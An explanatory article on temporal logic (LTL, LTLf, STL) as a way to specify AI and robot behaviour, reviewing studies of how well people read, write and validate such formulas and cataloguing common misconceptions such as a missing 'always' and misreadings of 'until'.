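# Do human overseers understand logical explanations of AI behaviour?

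## What is a logical explanation of AI behaviour, and what counts as understanding one?

A logical explanation of AI behaviour states what a system does, must do or must not do, in a language whose symbols have exact mathematical meanings. When the statement sets a requirement, engineers call it a formal specification. Designers of hardware and communication protocols have relied on formal specifications for decades, and roboticists now use them to tell machines where to go and what to avoid. Many researchers also claim that people who oversee an AI system can understand it because its rules are written in logic. On this view, a supervisor who cannot interpret a neural network's internal numbers could still read the rule and know how the machine will behave.

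Experiments are needed to find out whether supervisors can do so. To follow the experiments, a reader needs to know what the formulas mean and what the participants were asked to do with them.

### Traces and temporal logic

The logics in question describe behaviour over time. Their basic object is the trace: one possible run of a system, as a sequence of states. Take a robot that carries parcels through an office building, and suppose its log records once a second whether its warning lamp is on, whether it is moving and whether it is handing over a parcel. One four-state trace is:

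{lamp}, {lamp, moving}, {lamp, moving}, {lamp, deliver}

Each pair of braces lists the facts that are true in that second, and any fact not listed is false. The robot stands still with its lamp lit, drives for two seconds, then stops and hands over the parcel.

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, adds operators for time to the ordinary logical connectives (¬ for not, ∧ for and, → for if-then). The formal definitions below follow *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues). In them, σ is a trace whose states are numbered from 0, σ(j) is the part of the trace from state j onwards, and ⊨ means "satisfies".

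| Operator | In English | Formal meaning | On the robot's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(x), always | x holds now and in every later state | σ(j) ⊨ x for every j | G(lamp) is true |
| F(x), eventually | x holds now or in some later state | σ(j) ⊨ x for some j | F(deliver) is true, because of the last state |
| X(x), next | x holds in the next state | σ(1) ⊨ x | X(moving) is true, though the robot is still at first |
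| x U y, until | y holds now or later, and x holds in every state before that | σ(j) ⊨ y for some j, and σ(i) ⊨ x for every i < j | lamp U deliver is true; moving U deliver is false, because the robot starts at rest |

The logical definition of "until" (U) settles two points that the English word leaves open. The second fact must become true at some point, so "lamp U deliver" is false if the robot never delivers, however long the lamp stays lit. The first fact may also remain true after that, so the formula is true here even though the lamp is still on at the moment of delivery.

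Operators also nest, and swapping the order of G and F changes the meaning. For a gate, G(F(open)) means that at every moment the gate opens now or later, so it opens again and again without end. For a car, F(G(arrived)) means that the car eventually reaches its destination and stays there. *LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025) gives both as typical properties that engineers want to state.

Pnueli's logic describes runs that never end, which suits a server or a traffic light. A four-state example fits it if the last state repeats forever. LTLf, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi defined in 2013, uses the same notation for runs that stop, and this changes whether some formulas are true. G(X(lamp)) is true of the robot's trace if the last state repeats. If the trace stops after four states, the formula is false, as it is for any finite trace, because the last state has no next state in which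 the lamp could be on. LTLf therefore adds an operator, weak next, which counts as true at the end of a trace.

Finite traces make some rules much shorter. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues describe a philosopher who must eat her ice cream before it melts if she wants it. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G(wants → F(eats)) is enough. The LTL version needs an extra symbol for "melted" and four clauses: the ice cream starts unmelted, it eventually melts, it stays melted, and until it melts, whenever she wants to eat it, she does so before it melts.

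Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measured quantities. Its basic facts are comparisons such as gap ≥ 6, and its operators carry time windows. Suppose the robot measures its distance from the nearest person and reads 9, 7, 5 and 8 metres at seconds 0 to 3. Then G[0,1](gap ≥ 6) is true because both readings in the window are at least 6. G[0,3](gap ≥ 6) is false because of the 5, and F[2,3](gap ≥ 8) is true because of the final 8. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines the until formula φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ as true at time t if φ₂ holds at some time t₁ between t+a and t+b, and φ₁ holds at every time from t up to, but not including, t₁. The window applies only to φ₂, so φ₁ has to hold from time t even if the window opens later.

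### Imposed rules, learned rules and reasons

Such formulas reach an overseer in three ways, and the overseer's job differs with each. First, engineers may impose a formula on a system. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a way to build robot controllers from missions written in STL. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) build rules into a program that predicts what will happen in a simple game. One rule forbids the player and a wall from occupying the same square. In such cases, the overseer should judge a rule before it takes effect.

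A program can also learn a formula from behaviour. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, start from runs that a user labels acceptable or unacceptable. In their example, the user wants a robot to follow every pickup with a delivery, and to pick up nothing else in between. The right formula is G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver)). A similar formula, G(pickup → F(X(deliver))), requires only that some delivery follow each pickup. To choose between them, the program shows the user a run that satisfies only the second formula: pickup, pickup, deliver. The user labels it unacceptable, so the program discards that formula. The program found the right formula after 16 labelled runs, though the user in these tests was simulated. The program never has the user judge whether a finished formula is correct, because Roy and Huang do not expect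 non-experts to be able to tell.

Finally, logic can supply the reason for a single outcome. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, imagine a delivery agent that must eventually serve every request and charge in the state right after any low-battery warning. A two-state run ends with a low battery, which breaks the rule. One kind of reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees this verdict whatever else changes. Here, "low battery in the last state" is enough, because no charging can follow it. The other kind is a minimal set of changes that would reverse the verdict, such as adding a delivery to the first state and removing the request and the warning from the second.

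Sufficient reasons are short, but a single case can have many of them. Fionda and colleagues computed them for six real event logs. Among the cases where the program could list them all, the median number per case ranged from 12 in one log to 177 in another, while the median reason contained only four to six facts. With that many reasons, a person or a program has to choose which ones to show.

### Verification and validation, safety and liveness

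Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that the specification is what people want. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) takes this distinction from a software engineering standard of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, under which validation means checking whether a product "solves the right problems". Other fields define the two terms slightly differently. Machines can often verify a system by simulation or mathematical proof, but they cannot finish validating its specification, because what people want is in their heads.

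The difference matters in practice. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher quoted by Hurley and colleagues, attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than faults in implementing them. If she is right, a robot can follow a verified rule exactly and still do harm, and readable formulas matter most when a person has to notice that the rule itself is wrong.

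A person validating a rule has to look for two kinds of failure. A safety requirement, such as G(¬collision), is violated if something bad ever happens. A liveness requirement, such as F(deliver), is violated if something good never happens. A robot that never leaves its dock meets the safety requirement but not the liveness requirement, while one that knocks people over on its way may still meet the liveness requirement.

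Logicians distinguish safety rules from liveness rules by when a failure shows. A run that breaks a safety rule has what *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) calls a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. No finite beginning of an endless run can break the liveness rule F(deliver), since the parcel may still arrive. But if the rule is "deliver within 30 seconds" and the parcel has not arrived by second 31, the rule has failed for good, so by the bad-prefix test it is a safety rule. Robotics researchers still tend to call reaching a goal in time "liveness", which fits what a reader of the rule has to think about.

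### Four tests of understanding

Researchers have used four main tasks to test whether someone understands a formula. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) sets out the first three. In trace matching, a participant sees a formula and one trace and decides whether the trace satisfies the formula. In the reading task, the participant translates a formula into English. A good answer for ¬F(¬x) is "x is always true". In the writing task, the participant translates English into a formula, such as "x holds after one or more steps" into X(F(x)).

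Participants consistently made the fewest errors on matching questions and the most on writing questions, with reading questions in between. In the later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, students who had met LTL only in a textbook got 27% of the matching questions wrong, 48% of the reading questions and 66% of the writing questions. The same class showed the same order in a longer test after a lecture on LTL, as did two further groups of students. Researchers recruited through a symposium on finite-trace logic had error rates of 8%, 20% and 34%. Some of the gap comes from the question format, because a participant who guesses on a yes-or-no matching question is right half the time, while guessing is little help in writing a formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues point out that someone can answer a reading question by rendering Red U Green as "Red is on until Green is on" without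 revealing what they take "until" to mean. They added the matching questions partly for that reason.

The fourth task is validation. The participant sees a formula and a goal, and judges whether every trace the formula allows is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) gave this task to 62 people as a capture-the-flag game.

A small rule shows how far this is from the other three. Suppose the parcel robot must deliver and must never go onto the stairs, where it would fall. An engineer proposes:

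(¬stairs) U deliver

Matching a run to the rule is easy. For example, a run in which the robot drives, drives, delivers and then waits satisfies it. It is also easy to read the rule as "the robot keeps off the stairs until it delivers". The rule doesn't apply after the delivery, so a run in which the robot drives, drives, delivers and then rolls down the stairs also satisfies it. Someone who can match and read the rule may well approve it anyway, because the sentence sounds like the goal.

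With only two facts and four states, there are 256 possible traces. The rule allows 170 of them, but only 15 of those contain a delivery and no stairs. The correct rule, G(¬stairs) ∧ F(deliver), allows exactly those 15.

In the matching task the experimenter supplies the trace, but in validation the reader has to think of the trace that matters, with no hint from the formula. One bad trace is enough to reject a rule, whereas approving one by checking traces requires checking them all. With ten facts and thirty states there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable traces, so nobody approves a realistic rule this way. The reader needs an argument that covers every trace at once, which is closer to proving a small theorem than to reading a sentence.

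The same gap exists for computers. Fionda and colleagues note that a program can check one finite trace against a formula in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Deciding whether at least one trace satisfies an LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Looking for a loophole is a problem of this second type, because it means deciding whether some trace satisfies the rule but defeats its purpose. Software can often do this for small rules, but it first needs the purpose written as a formula, which somebody then has to validate.

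The evidence that validation is also the hardest task for people is less direct than the evidence on the other three tasks. Siu and colleagues found lower scores in their game than Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues had found for matching. But Siu's participants chose among three answers instead of two, and most had little or no background in formal methods, the branch of computing that works with such logics. The ranking is therefore based as much on the structure of the task as on the scores.

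### The claim that logic is readable, and who has tested it

Papers that call temporal logic interpretable rarely explain why. Siu and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as follows. A formula is short, and nearly every symbol and number in it has a stated meaning. A deep neural network, by contrast, has a vast number of weights, and no one can say what a single weight deep inside it represents. Readers who disagree about what a formula means can also check the definitions to see who is right.

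That is an advantage, and it explains why so much effort goes into making formulas short. *Guided by Stars* (2025), for example, describes how to simplify formulas that a program has learned from data to make them more interpretable. But a reader can still fail to find the right reading of a formula whose meaning is fixed. The rules of chess are exact and fit on a page or two, but knowing them does not tell a player which positions are lost. Siu and colleagues quote a formula that another team's program had learned from data. It means that if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v_y is at least 3.31 from 473 to 490; otherwise y falls below 10.54 at some time between 473 and 491. Every symbol in the formula has a definition, but the definitions don't tell a reader whether it describes good behaviour.

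Opinions about readability do not show whether people understand a formula either. Annotators in *RESTL* (2025) preferred one system's STL formulas as more concise and readable, but this preference does not establish whether they could tell what the formulas allow.

Siu and colleagues also checked how many researchers had tested the claim that people can interpret formal specifications before making it. They searched Web of Science for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 made the claim. The team scored these with a method from *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017), originally devised for papers at a workshop. Three cited social science research in support of the claim. None of the 25 built that research into its algorithm, and none tested whether anyone other than its own authors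 could interpret the formulas.

Twenty-five papers from one database are a small sample. Even if 11% of papers in the larger literature did test on people, a random draw of twenty-five would include none about one time in twenty. The result shows that testing was not a normal part of making the claim, but it does not prove that nobody tests.

A larger count covers explainable AI as a whole. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers in the Scopus database. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on people.

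The 0.7% figure surely underestimates how many papers test on people, because the team did not read the other 18,001 papers and so missed any user study whose abstract used different words. Suh and colleagues allow that their search might be off by a factor of ten, which would give 7%. Two smaller surveys that they cite found higher rates still. Nauta and colleagues found evaluation with users in one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences, and Wells and Bednarz found user testing in 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning. But not every study with people tests understanding. Many of the 128 asked participants little more than whether the explanation seemed explainable, and 13 did not report how many people took part. The counts for temporal logic and explainable AI are also not independent, because both come from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and share an author, Ho Chit Siu.

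Researchers still make this claim. Roy and Huang call temporal logic "compact and interpretable", but in the same paper they decline to ask non-experts about a whole formula. Andreoni and colleagues write that their model, whose internal states are truth values for named concepts, allows "direct human interpretation". Their experiments address four questions: whether the model recognises the concepts in images, whether its predictions stay accurate over long runs, whether it plans safely, and which version of the logic trains best.

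## Which mistakes do people make when they read and write temporal logic?

The most detailed evidence comes from two linked studies. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues recall that the first began after two of them attended a research talk on using LTL to plan robots' movements. The speaker, a roboticist, made a mistake in a short introduction to the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it. The team then spent two years collecting the errors that students and researchers make, and published a catalogue of them in 2022. In 2024 Greenman, Prasad and colleagues extended the catalogue to finite traces and to beginners.

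Both teams were looking for misconceptions, or wrong ideas about what an operator or formula means, rather than slips of attention. Physics teachers have long made this distinction with concept inventories, which are multiple-choice tests where each wrong option matches a particular misconception. For example, a child who answers 7 to "4 × 3" probably thinks that × means addition. The project's long-term aim is to create such a test for LTL.

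### How the studies worked

The 2022 study had four rounds. The first took place in spring 2020 with 90 students in an applied logic course at a private US university. They heard two lectures on LTL and then used Quizius, a program in which students answer one another's questions and add their own. Quizius shows a question more often when students disagree on the answer. The instructor supplied eight starting questions for each direction of translation, and the students wrote most of the rest. Having students write questions guards against the "expert blind spot", the tendency of specialists to overlook what learners find hard.

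The researchers identified 15 suspected misconceptions from about 1,800 answers. They used the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions to build a 19-question survey, with nine questions on matching formulas to traces, five on reading formulas and five on writing them. All the questions concerned a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. In the second round, 57 students from the following year's class took the survey after four lectures, a lab session and two assignments. In the third, 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, most of them working in formal methods, each answered nine randomly chosen questions. In the fourth, 11 students from a later class explained their reasoning aloud as they worked through a version about a locomotive.

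Software could check whether a student's formula was logically equivalent to the right one, but people had to judge why an answer was wrong. Two authors independently sorted wrong formulas in small batches, meeting after each one to revise their list of labels. On a final set of 28 formulas, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of the eleven final labels name a kind of misunderstanding. The others cover missing parentheses, sensible but unintended readings of the question, and answers too muddled to classify.

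The 2024 study added five data sets with more than 3,000 answers. Two came from successive classes at a public UK university, and both classes had heard lectures on LTL and LTLf. A third came from people the team reached through a symposium on finite-trace logics in AI. The last two came from an embedded systems course at a private US university. Its students first took an easier survey after reading a textbook chapter, then a slightly revised version of the 2022 survey after a lecture.

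| Group | People | Matching errors | Reading errors | Writing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 study, round 2: students | 57 | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 2022 study, round 3: researchers | 29 | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 2022 study, round 4: students, aloud | 11 | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 2024 study: UK students, 2023 | 22 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 2024 study: UK students, 2024 | 18 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 2024 study: LTLf symposium | 24 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
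| 2024 study: US students, textbook only | 31 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 2024 study: US students, after lecture | 24 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The matching figures for 2022 are minimums because they include only labelled mistakes. All the percentages are shares of answers, not of people.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues conclude that participants generally did well at reading. That is fair for a class exercise but less reassuring for oversight, because participants described between one in seven and one in four formulas wrongly, even though the formulas had only a handful of operators and at most two lights. Roy and Huang have users label runs instead, which is the task people do best.

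Error rates for LTL vary widely between groups. On essentially the same 19 questions, the UK class of 2023 got 8% wrong, the second-round students about 24%, and the US students who had heard one lecture 36%. The symposium figures don't show the best that specialists can do, because the participants had 15 minutes on the first day, with no reminder of how LTLf works, and only 11 of the 24 said they knew that logic in particular. The symposium questions were drawn at random from the survey given to the UK students of 2023, who did better on all three tasks.

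### Leaving out "always" or "eventually"

In the traces that follow, the last state repeats forever unless the text says otherwise.

A formula with no G at the front starts from the first state only. Many participants supplied the G in their heads. One reading question used this formula:

red → X(X(X(red)))

It means that if red is on in the first state, it is also on in the fourth. The common misreading is that whenever red is on, it is on again three states later. The two readings disagree on this trace:

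{}, {red}, {}

Red is off in the first state, so the formula is true. Someone who misreads it this way would conclude that it is false, because red comes on in the second state and is off three states later. Four of the 29 researchers made this mistake, although only about 17 of them would have seen the question. Four of the 11 students who worked aloud also made it.

People tend to leave out a G when they write formulas. This was the most common writing error in all three later rounds, and it appeared at least once on every writing question. Sometimes the missing G belongs inside the formula. For example, "once red comes on, blue stays on forever from that moment" should be written G(red → G(blue)). Without the inner G, the trace {red, blue}, {} satisfies the formula, although blue goes off after one state.

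These two habits can hide each other. Suppose an engineer wants the parcel robot to stop one second after a person comes near, at any time, and writes:

person → X(¬moving)

Without the G, the rule applies only if a person is near in the first second. A reviewer who mentally adds the missing G will read the rule as the engineer meant it and approve it. For the rest of the run, the robot may drive on even if a person is near, and verification will report no violation.

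Newer data show a similar pattern. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 254 users of an online tutor based on the catalogue had answered 2,261 questions by April 2025 and got 23% wrong. The missing G accounted for 29% of the wrong answers, more than any other misconception. However, this ranking is partly a result of the tutor's design, because learners who miss a G then receive more formulas that contain one.

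A missing "eventually" is rarer. The simplest case is a formula that consists of nothing but:

red

It is true if red is on in the first state. Some participants accepted this trace anyway:

{green, blue}, {red, green, blue}

They reasoned that red is on at some point, which is what F(red) means. This error appeared in 12 matching answers in the second round, two in the fourth round, and none among the researchers.

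A reader who assumes an "eventually" that isn't in the rule thinks the rule is looser than it is, and may reject a good rule or fail to see how much it requires. Overseers should worry more about readers who assume a missing "always", because they think the rule is stricter than it is and believe in a protection that does not exist.

### Two misreadings of "until"

One reading question exposed two different errors about "until":

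(red U blue) ∧ G(red)

The right answer is that red is always on and blue comes on at some point. In slides for a talk on the study, Greenman and colleagues show two typical wrong answers. One is "Red is always on", which leaves out blue. The other is "This statement can never be satisfied".

The first answer treats U as if its second fact need not arrive. Logicians have a separate operator for that meaning, called weak until. The plain formula red U blue shows the difference on a trace in which red stays on and nothing else happens:

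{red}

By definition, red U blue is false here, but under the weak reading it is true. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues found this misconception in half of the second-round class and in nine of the 11 students who worked aloud. It also appeared in two of the researchers' matching answers. That is a small number, but each researcher saw only four matching questions, so only about half of the researchers would have seen the one designed to test for it.

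The practical harm depends on who makes the mistake. A reader who assumes the weak meaning of U overlooks a promise, such as that a delivery will happen. A writer can demand more than a robot can guarantee. For example, "brake U clear" requires the path to clear at some point, which a robot with no control over the path cannot ensure. A program asked to build a controller from the rule may then find that none exists, which at least alerts the engineer to a problem.

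The answer that the statement can never be satisfied comes from the second error. It treats "until" as exclusive, so that red must go off when blue comes on. Here is a trace that separates this reading from the definition:

{red}, {red, blue}

The formula red U blue is true of this trace but false under the exclusive reading. This mistake appeared in 15 reading answers in the first of the three later rounds, one in the second and five in the third. It appeared in none of the written formulas, and the researchers added the label for it only when they moved on from the formulas to the English answers.

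English supports both readings, which makes the error hard to notice. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, contrast two sentences about a robot. If its motor is on until it reaches the destination, most people expect the motor to stop there. If it won't leave the dock until its battery is full, it need not leave at that instant. To make the motor stop, the engineer has to write:

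motor U (¬motor ∧ destination)

The shorter formula, motor U destination, allows the motor to keep running after arrival. As with the missing "always", people who misread the formula see a restriction that it doesn't contain.

### Conditions at the wrong moment

Logical "and" and "if-then" do not move time forward. The formula red ∧ blue requires both lights to be on in the same state. Two students and two researchers used it for "red, and then blue", which should be red ∧ X(blue). The trace {red}, {blue} satisfies the second formula but not the first. Another 13 answers contained a similar mistake with "if-then". Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues note that PSL, a specification language for hardware, has a version of "if-then" whose second half applies one step later. They take these errors as support for including such an operator.

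People also shift conditions when they read. The formula F(red) → G(blue) means that if red ever comes on, blue is on throughout, from the first state onwards. One answer in the slides was that red is on at some point, "after which Blue is on". Consider:

{}, {red}, {blue}

The answer fits this trace, but the formula is false of it because blue is off at the start. The answer is also wrong to state that red will come on, because the formula is true of a panel on which no light ever comes on. Similarly, the rule "if there is an emergency, the robot stops" does not imply that an emergency will happen, and a run without one satisfies the rule.

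Nested "next" operators cause another timing error. X(X(X(red))) concerns one state, the fourth. Some beginners take it to cover a stretch of states, so that blue → X(X(X(blue))) comes to mean that whenever blue is on, it "will stay on for the next 3 states". This reading also supplies a missing "always". To see the effect of the nested operators alone, compare X(X(X(red))) with the claim that red is on in each of the next three states:

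{}, {}, {}, {red}

The formula is true, and the claim is false.

The same idea led to 11 wrong answers when students in the US course had to write that red cannot stay on for three states in a row. They wrote:

G(¬X(X(X(red))))

This formula forbids red in every state from the fourth onwards and does not restrict the first three. It accepts the sequence {red}, {red}, {red}, {}, which it was meant to rule out. It also rejects the sequence {}, {}, {}, {red}, {}, where red is on only once.

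The first-round answers suggested this misconception, but Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues set it aside when very few people in the later rounds showed it. It reappeared in 2024 among students who had only just met LTL. None of the UK students or symposium participants made the mistake, and the researchers suspect that teaching corrects it easily.

Some difficulties with nesting have more to do with programming than with time. One respondent quoted in the slides objected that X(F(red)) makes no sense, because "eventually should already evaluate to true or false". In LTL, F(red) can have a different truth value in each state. On the trace {red}, {}, it is true in the first state and false in the second, so X(F(red)) is false. The objection would be right in most programming languages, where a call returns a value and asking for that value one step later adds nothing.

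### Errors that specialists share

The error with the strongest hold on experienced people concerns "exactly once". Asked to write that red is on in exactly one state, many participants gave:

F(red ∧ X(G(¬red)))

The formula requires a state in which red is on and after which it stays off. It does not restrict what happens before that state, so this trace satisfies it:

{red}, {}, {red}, {}

Red is on twice. The participants seem to have assumed that F picks out the first state in which red is on, which would make the formula right. A correct version is (¬red) U (red ∧ X(G(¬red))), which keeps red off until the one state in which it is on.

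In the 2022 study, two formal methods researchers, 12 second-round students and three fourth-round students made this assumption about F. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper and in robotics talks. In the 2024 study, 14 people gave the faulty formula for "exactly once". The counts imply that four of them were in the symposium group, where only about ten people would have received that question. The proportion is very uncertain with so few people, but expertise clearly did not eliminate the error. The error is also dangerous for oversight. If "red" stands for "the robot crosses the public road", a rule that seems to allow one crossing allows any number.

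Researchers who study these mistakes make them too. In their catalogue, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues report that students often added an unnecessary operator, as in G(red) U (¬red). They call this formula unsatisfiable, but it is true whenever red is off in the first state, because "until" requires nothing of its left side if the right side holds at once. They also list F(x) as too weak a substitute for (¬x) U x, and Prasad and colleagues repeat the example in their paper on the tutor. The two formulas are equivalent. If x is ever true, there is a first state in which it is true, and x is false in every state before that. Neither mistake by the researchers affects the students' error rates much, because software compared the students' formulas with the correct ones.

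### What changes when the trace ends

Finite traces add errors of their own, mostly about length. One formula from the 2024 survey shows how much depends on whether the run stops:

G(red → (X(¬red) ∧ X(X(red))))

On endless traces, the formula means that once red comes on, it blinks on and off forever. Some participants in 2022 described it as "red blinks forever", forgetting that red may never come on. On finite traces, the formula is true only if red is never on, because every state with red on requires red to be on again two states later, so the trace could never end. Seven answers in 2024 missed this, including one from the symposium group. One of the seven was that the trace must have at least three states.

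The reverse error is to assume that a next state exists. The LTLf formula red ∧ ¬X(blue) is true of a trace with the single state {red}, because there is no next state where blue could be on. Four answers described the formula as requiring a second state without blue. Writers made similar mistakes with weak next, which is true at the end of a trace. For a light that starts on and then alternates, nine UK students' answers accepted a trace with only one state, although the question described a first and a second state.

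Some equations also hold on only one kind of trace. The formulas ¬X(a) and X(¬a) are equivalent on endless traces but not on finite ones, where ¬X(a) is true in the last state and X(¬a) is false. G(F(a)) and F(G(a)) are equivalent only on finite traces, where both mean that a is true in the last state. The symposium participants got 21% of such equations wrong, compared with 7% for each of the UK classes. A reviewer therefore has to know which of the two logics the engineer used.

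### Separating misconceptions from slips

We can't tell from a wrong answer alone why a student gave it. A student who accepts red U blue on a trace where blue never comes on may think that U is weak, or may have misread the trace or clicked the wrong button. In the second round, students explained their matching answers in writing. In the fourth, one of the authors met each of the 11 students on a video call for 25 minutes and asked them to reason aloud. A student who notes that blue never comes on, but accepts the trace because red stays on, has misunderstood "until", while one who overlooked a state can notice the mistake while explaining.

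When students were unsure what an operator meant, the interviewer asked them to describe the possible meanings, choose one and continue with it. This kept the interview moving and made their assumptions explicit. But students may have made some errors because they had to choose a meaning, not because they firmly believed it was right.

Some students accepted a trace for the bare formula "red" when red came on late. None of the students who worked aloud in the interviews showed any sign of believing that matching may begin partway through the trace. The interviews could therefore also rule out this confusion about the task, rather than the logic, as an explanation.

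The researchers' answers are harder to interpret. To save their time, the third-round survey did not require them to explain their matching answers, so their two weak-until errors could be slips. Their written formulas are better evidence, because several people are unlikely to write the same well-formed but faulty formula by accident.

Correct answers can also hide misconceptions. For example, (x U y) ∧ F(y) is equivalent to x U y, but the redundant F(y) suggests that the writer thinks U alone does not require y to happen. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues found such cases in spot checks but did not count them, so the figures for each misconception may be too low.

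### How far the numbers carry

The choice of questions pushes the error rates up. Quizius favoured questions that people answered differently, and the researchers then kept those that had exposed the most misconceptions. The rates therefore show how people do on formulas known to be tricky, and a random sample of engineers' formulas might produce fewer errors. Some of the English was also ambiguous. In the second round, 18 written answers were right for a sensible reading that the researchers had not intended. For instance, "will turn on" can imply that a light must be off first. If those answers are all among the 47% marked wrong, as the tallies suggest, no longer counting them as errors lowers the figure to about 41%. After the team reworded the questions, only one researcher's answer had this problem.

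Other features of the studies may lead them to understate how many errors people would make in practice. Three lights and one short formula are far simpler than a working robot's specification, in which dozens of rules may interact. Nearly all the participants also had some preparation. Siu and colleagues reviewed the experiments published up to 2023 and found none that included people without any training in formal methods. The US students who had only read a textbook were the closest to untrained, and they made the most errors.

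The samples are narrow. All the students in the 2022 study took the same course with the same instructor, and those in the 2024 study came from two elective courses. The 29 researchers were volunteers the team reached through colleagues. Some of the symposium group may have been colleagues of attendees rather than attendees. One person's wrong idea could also count twice, because most questions in the finite-trace survey's reading and writing parts asked for both an LTL and an LTLf answer. For example, the 24 faulty "exactly once" formulas came from only 14 people.

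Participants also worked without the tools that engineers use. A program that displays example traces, or checks a formula against a model of the system, would expose some of these errors, but not all. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues point out that if an engineer builds the same wrong idea into both the system and its specification, the two agree and the checker finds no counterexample.

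## Why do people misread logic?

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues' catalogue sorts errors by what is wrong with the formula, such as a missing G. It covers the causes of these errors less fully, and causes matter because different ones call for different remedies. Researchers have proposed three causes. First, everyday English leaves much of its meaning unstated, and people may forget to put that meaning into a formula or may read it into one. Second, people may reason poorly about "if" and "not" in any notation. Third, the English requirement itself may be unclear, because competent readers disagree about what it means.

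### Meaning that English leaves unstated

"The robot unloaded the parcel and returned to its dock" suggests that the robot unloaded first. But "and" means only that both things happened, since a speaker can add "but not in that order" without contradiction. Linguists use this cancellation test to separate what a sentence states from what listeners infer, and they call the study of such inferences pragmatics. *When Order Matters and When It Doesn't* tracks the timing of the inference about order in three experiments on electrical brain responses. In temporal logic, "and" doesn't imply an order, so an engineer who wants one has to write it explicitly.

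In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (2025), Gordon, a computer scientist at Drexel University, asked how many of the catalogued errors such effects could explain. Gordon took the wrong formulas from the last two rounds of the 2022 study, in which researchers and students translated five English sentences into LTL. By then the study's team had reworded the sentences that had confused earlier participants. Gordon compared each wrong formula with the sentence and the right answer to check whether a plausible difference in unstated meaning would account for the mistake. It did for 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25.

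Three of the researchers' mistakes involved "and" in the sense of "and then". One came from the question about a light that is on exactly once, for which a researcher wrote:

(¬red) U (red ∧ G(¬red))

In English, "red is on and it is off for good" would make sense, because a listener assumes the second half happens later. In LTL, G includes the present state, so the part in brackets requires red to be on and off at once, and no trace can satisfy the formula. The correct version ends with X(G(¬red)). Two students made the same mistake with "if-then", writing G(red → G(¬red)), which forbids red altogether, instead of G(red → X(G(¬red))).

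Listeners also assume that a story's events happen in the order of telling, and that each new event moves the story's clock forward. Another researcher seems to have expected the same of a formula. The sentence required red, whenever it is on, to go off in "the next state" and come back on in the one after. The researcher's answer was:

F(red) → X(¬red ∧ X(red))

In a story, "the next state" would count from the moment red came on. But F(red) does not move LTL's clock, so the formula is about the second and third states of the trace, whenever red comes on. If the last state repeats forever, it accepts this trace:

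{}, {}, {red}

Red comes on in the third state and never goes off again, which is what the sentence rules out.

The effect Gordon found most often concerns repetition. "The door will open when you approach" can describe one visit or every visit, and linguists call the every-visit reading habitual. The habitual reading needs a G at the front of the formula, as in G(approach → F(open)). Gordon linked eight of the researchers' mistakes and ten of the students' to confusion between the two readings, and nearly all of these were the missing-G error from the catalogue.

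In 23 of the 24 mistakes that Gordon linked to language, the participant left out something the formula needed. In the other, the participant added a meaning the sentence was not meant to have. This fits the idea that people write formulas as they write sentences, trusting the reader to fill in the rest. Most participants typed the word "implies" instead of an arrow, which may have strengthened the habit.

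However, the figures of 12 in 15 and 12 in 25 are uncertain. Gordon did all the coding alone, with a second pass several weeks later, and started without a fixed list of causes. Gordon counted a mistake even if the linguistic effect explained only part of it. The published breakdown also gives no type for at least two of the 12 mistakes, since it lists four linked mistakes by researchers for the fifth sentence but only two labels.

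The habitual label is also open to doubt because seven of its 18 uses are for the two sentences that begin with "whenever", a word that seems to leave little room for a single occasion. Gordon defends the label with the example "Whenever Tom commits that fix I must merge", where "whenever" refers to one unknown moment. That reading is possible but strained for a panel of lights. A simpler explanation is that some participants did not realise that a bare formula applies only to the first state. Participants also supplied a missing G when they read formulas, where there was no English sentence to mislead them. Gordon's data cannot settle whether they treated the formula itself as a habitual sentence, in which case the misconception about G and the habit of language would be the same thing.

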